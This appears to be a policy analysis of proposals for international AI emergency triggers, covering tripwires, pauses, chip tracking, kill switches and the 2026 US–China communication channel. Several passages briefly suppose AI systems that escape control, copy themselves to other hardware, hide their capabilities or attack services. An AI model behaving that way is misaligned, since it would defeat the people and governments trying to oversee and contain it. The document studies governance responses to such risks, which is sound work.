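The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories want national safety authorities to commit to measures including "tripwires". They don't define the term, which usually means a level of capability that sets off a prepared response. They also propose early-warning thresholds, above which states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case (a detailed argument that the system is safe) before further training or deployment. The developer would have to wait until the experts decide, so the default favours caution.

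In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, which first appeared in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese regulators should make developers' safety frameworks compulsory. Developers would test their own models, so they would usually determine whether there was an emergency, although regulators and outside evaluators could also run tests. In an emergency, the developer would restrict or suspend access to the dangerous model and report to the authorities. Compute providers could cut off a runaway model's access to the hardware it needed to spread.

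In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a TIME article from late 2025, the legal scholar Jon Truby calls for a UN system for responding to AI emergencies. Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and that no single country can cope with. A credible suspicion that AI is involved would be enough. A global coordinator would quickly convene governments, and possible measures include slowing down high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Truby doesn't specify which UN official would declare the emergency or whether governments could stop the declaration. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, summarises a second article that adds shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with an escaped system.

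| Proposal | Who makes the finding | Default if nobody decides | What starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Not specified | Draft treaties stay unused, but domestic powers start automatically | Threat reporting, data requests, temporary restrictions |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Unclear | A pause in the model's development |
| Scher and colleagues | The Director-General in urgent cases, otherwise the United States and China together | Urgent changes lapse after 30 days, and other proposals fail | Tighter limits on training and research |
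| IDAIS | National authorities and independent experts | A model above the early-warning threshold waits for approval | Further training or release needs approval, and contingency plans apply |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly the developer | No emergency measures | Stronger safeguards, restricted access, reports to regulators |
| Truby | A UN mechanism, with no named official | Not specified | An international alert and containment measures |

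*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) names the WHO's Emergency Committee as a model for protocols that could suspend risky experiments, halt deployment and freeze financial flows. But that committee only gives advice, and governments would be much slower to accept a similar body with the power to stop a company's work.

### Which consequences could be automatic?

One finding shouldn't start every measure at once, because the measures differ so much in cost. Under the cost-loss rule, each measure has its own threshold, as some invented figures show:

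- Notifying other governments costs 1 and would avert a loss of 200, so its threshold is 0.5 per cent.
- Delaying a model's release for a month costs 100 and would avert 2,000, so its threshold is 5 per cent.
- A worldwide two-month pause in training costs 600 and would avert 4,000, so its threshold is 15 per cent.

If the institutes put the probability at 8 per cent, governments should notify each other and delay the release, but not pause training.

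The table ranks six possible consequences from lightest to heaviest. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Consequence | How it could start | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Automatically, within 24 hours of any one institute's report | – |
| Urgent meeting | Automatically, within 48 hours | – |
| Shared evaluation | Automatically | When the institutes have exchanged results |
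| Evaluator access | Automatically for the home country's institute, by consent for foreign ones | When testing is complete |
| Limits on deployment | Automatically for unreleased models, by vote for models already in wide use | After 30 days, unless governments vote to extend them |
| Pause in training | By vote | After 60 days, unless governments vote again |

The first two need very little agreement. Any institute should be able to start them alone, because if a report is wrong, officials have wasted only a few phone calls and an afternoon.

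In a shared evaluation, each institute would run the same tests on the models it can access and send the others its results, leaving out dangerous details. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the United States and Britain are close allies, so this is weak evidence that American and Chinese institutes could do the same.

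The home country's institute has to get access automatically, because a company with something to hide would otherwise gain from delay. But Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China can't accept giving foreign evaluators access to confidential model weights and training processes. A treaty that required this would probably never come into force.

Some limits on deployment are much more disruptive than others. Delaying an unreleased model for 30 days costs its developer some revenue. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks already depend on could cause an emergency, so governments should have to vote on it. A limit could also apply to a single function. For example, in February 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people but kept the rest of the service running.

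A pause in training is the hardest case. Scholefield and colleagues would have it follow directly from the institutes' finding, which avoids the paralysis of 1973. But the oil treaty also made its heaviest measures automatic, and members responded by avoiding the finding that would trigger them. A safety institute would face at least as much pressure as the IEA's Secretariat if its finding could stop its own country's leading company from training. If the pause needed a separate vote, the institute could report the danger without also deciding whether to pause training.

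Requiring a vote will make it more likely that a real emergency goes undeclared. The EU's governments never voted on temporary protection in 2015, but agreed to it quickly in 2022, when they wanted to act and had already written the rules. Drafting the terms of a pause in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, would mean the rules were ready, but it can't make governments willing to act.

A treaty could let 60 per cent of governments impose a pause, but if the United States or China refused to take part, the others would soon have to decide whether to continue without it. Scholefield and colleagues and Scher and colleagues both regard the two countries' participation as essential, because much of the most advanced AI development would carry on if either stayed out.

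A pause should also end on a fixed date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) instead discusses conditions for relaxing limits, such as each government submitting a report on its preparations for advanced AI. But a government that liked the restrictions could then prolong them by submitting its report late.

### Rivals may not trust the finder

In response to this objection, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run their own verification effort. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received, unfiltered, so that neither would have to rely on the body's judgement.

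The same draft has a weak inspection rule, though. A government must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request, but the Council can only make the request by consensus. While the United States and China are its only two members, either can block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's own Executive Council vote against it.

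A treaty could require wider agreement for heavier measures. One institute's finding would be enough for notification and a meeting, while a pause would need findings from both American and Chinese institutes. This largely answers the objection for light measures, where a malicious report does little harm. But a government that wanted to protect its own company could still block a pause by telling its institute to find nothing.

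### Companies hold the evidence

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Many governments can't force companies to hand it over quickly. According to TIME, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK had no emergency powers to compel information from AI companies or restrict access to their models. NUS's *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues that the main problem is between governments and companies more than between East and West.

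This is a good reason to start with domestic law. An international body can't demand records that its members have no right to see. Once governments have that right, a treaty can treat a refusal to provide the records as grounds for a finding, as the specimen capability trigger does.

Companies have less control over some other sources of information. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, cancelling any contract that silences them and offering them asylum abroad. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies. This would make a secret project harder to hide, since it would have to recruit from a small group in which people know each other. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outsiders watch models' public behaviour for unusual patterns, as financial regulators watch markets. This would miss anything a company hadn't released, including the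 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Events may outrun a 48-hour procedure

An AI emergency can develop faster than emergency procedures allow for. Software can copy itself in minutes, while the IEA's procedure allows eight days to block its measures. The deadlines that Scher and colleagues propose for disputes are shorter but still slow by comparison. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and Scher and colleagues concede that five days may be too long.

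Governments cannot meet fast enough to respond first, so whoever runs the AI system has to. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building two kinds of safeguard into models beforehand. A circuit breaker redirects a model when it starts to produce certain dangerous outputs, and a kill switch shuts the model down or suspends its use.

The developer can't switch off a stolen copy running on somebody else's computers. Stopping one may take cooperation from data centres in several countries within hours, so someone in each government has to be able to answer a request at night. Truby's proposal for a contact point in every country, staffed around the clock, would be cheap and would help a lot.

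Governments would still need to warn others with the same weakness 48 hours later, look for further copies and decide how long any restrictions should last. The objection is therefore decisive against a treaty that relies on a committee to contain an attack, but a treaty could still use a committee for these later tasks.

### A pause favours whoever cheats

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government that stopped while its rival secretly continued could lose its lead for nothing.

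Their answer is to track AI chips. They would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, a hidden group of 16 would take four years to carry out a training run of 10^24 operations. Anyone seriously trying to cheat would therefore need many more chips, which would use a lot of power and be harder to hide.

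Better algorithms would gradually weaken this protection. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, then after two years the same 16 chips could train an equivalent model in about five months. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. Limits on research are much harder to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm.

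A short pause limits how much anyone can gain by cheating. During a 60-day pause, a secret project could gain at most two months on its rivals, and only if it had enough hidden chips to work at full speed. But governments that voted for a pause couldn't check compliance without a chip-tracking system, and they can't build one in the middle of an emergency. According to The Future Society, no US agency can currently verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

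### A declared emergency could excuse abuse

Governments that can restrict AI services can also restrict what people read and write. This is a particular concern in China, where analysts see controlling information as the government's main priority in regulating AI, according to Zhang and colleagues. If an agreement defined an emergency loosely, governments could cite the agreement to shut down a chatbot that embarrassed them. Truby wants emergency powers to be lawful, proportionate and open to review, and Wilkinson and colleagues want judicial limits and strict transparency.

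Such principles are easier to enforce if the treaty lists the permitted measures and sets an end date for each. The treaty could also require the institutes to publish their reasons, and could exclude political speech from the grounds for an emergency.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give governments the most dangerous power in any of these proposals. A government with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be a last resort, and the draft forbids using them as a pretext for conquest or regime change, but no other body has to confirm the evidence first. A state's own belief was also enough to bring back the UN sanctions on Iran, but acting on that belief under this draft could start a war.

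Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is the greater threat to freedom, because an aligned superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. They may be right, but that argument supports restricting AI development in general. It doesn't justify letting one government bomb another's data centre based only on its own finding.

### Is it too early for binding triggers, or too late?

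Some sceptics think the heavier measures are unenforceable. When Anthropic called for a worldwide pause in frontier AI development in June 2026, Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore shared the company's concern but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, according to NUS's *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026). Hahn also pointed to Anthropic's own interest in a pause, which would stop rivals from overtaking a company near the front.

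Four months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that stopping alone does little good if competitors continue. The two positions are consistent, and together they support an international rule over voluntary promises. But they also suggest that any promise to pause may be abandoned when keeping it becomes difficult, even if it looked reasonable years earlier.

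A pause would have drawbacks even if everyone complied. Scher and colleagues list several in their own proposal, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information during verification, and harm to industry and financial markets. If governments set a threshold badly, a false alarm could trigger a pause with these drawbacks.

Other critics think triggers come too late. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues for prohibiting superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. They also expect chips to spread and secret facilities to appear while governments wait.

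This is the more serious criticism, because it applies even to a well-designed trigger. A trigger is useful only if the finding comes in time to act. That is more plausible for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where institutes can test for partial abilities, than for a system that hides what it can do. Someone who thinks the first clear evidence of superintelligence would arrive after humans had lost control should prefer a ban. But governments that won't accept a duty to pause in an emergency are even less likely to accept a permanent ban. Many might still accept a duty to notify.

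### What governments have accepted so far

The United Nations has set up two AI bodies. Dhar describes them in *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point* as an independent scientific panel that assesses risks and opportunities, and a forum where governments, companies and civil society discuss how to govern AI. Neither has the power to declare an emergency.

The EU's AI Act probably comes closest to a trigger. Independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The European Commission may then investigate and can eventually require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. An alert has no effect unless the Commission decides to act.

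China has planned more for AI emergencies than most countries have. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines issued that September divide incidents at AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, with steps for companies to take before, during and after each. In early 2026, regulators quickly restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies because of concerns about data security. None of this commits China to warn or consult other countries.

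The Future Society notes that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California requires developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York will require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives countries credit for having any emergency plan that covers AI and for having held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, which shows how basic preparations still are.

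Neither of the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, seems ready for binding limits. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that it currently prefers to shield the industry from regulation. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). President Xi is more cautious and has said that AI must develop under human control. In April 2025 he called for early risk warning and emergency response systems. But his government resists outside access, which rules out much of what foreigners would need to determine whether an emergency exists.

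Yet during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on the lightest measure, setting up a communication channel. Before the visit, the United States was seeking a "notification mechanism" for serious AI incidents, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

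*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official announcements, which use different names for the technology. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" for AI in general, while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents". The passages on the channel don't define an incident, require either side to report one, or set a deadline. Officials could use the channel to ask whether an attack came from the other side's AI, but the other side wouldn't have to answer.
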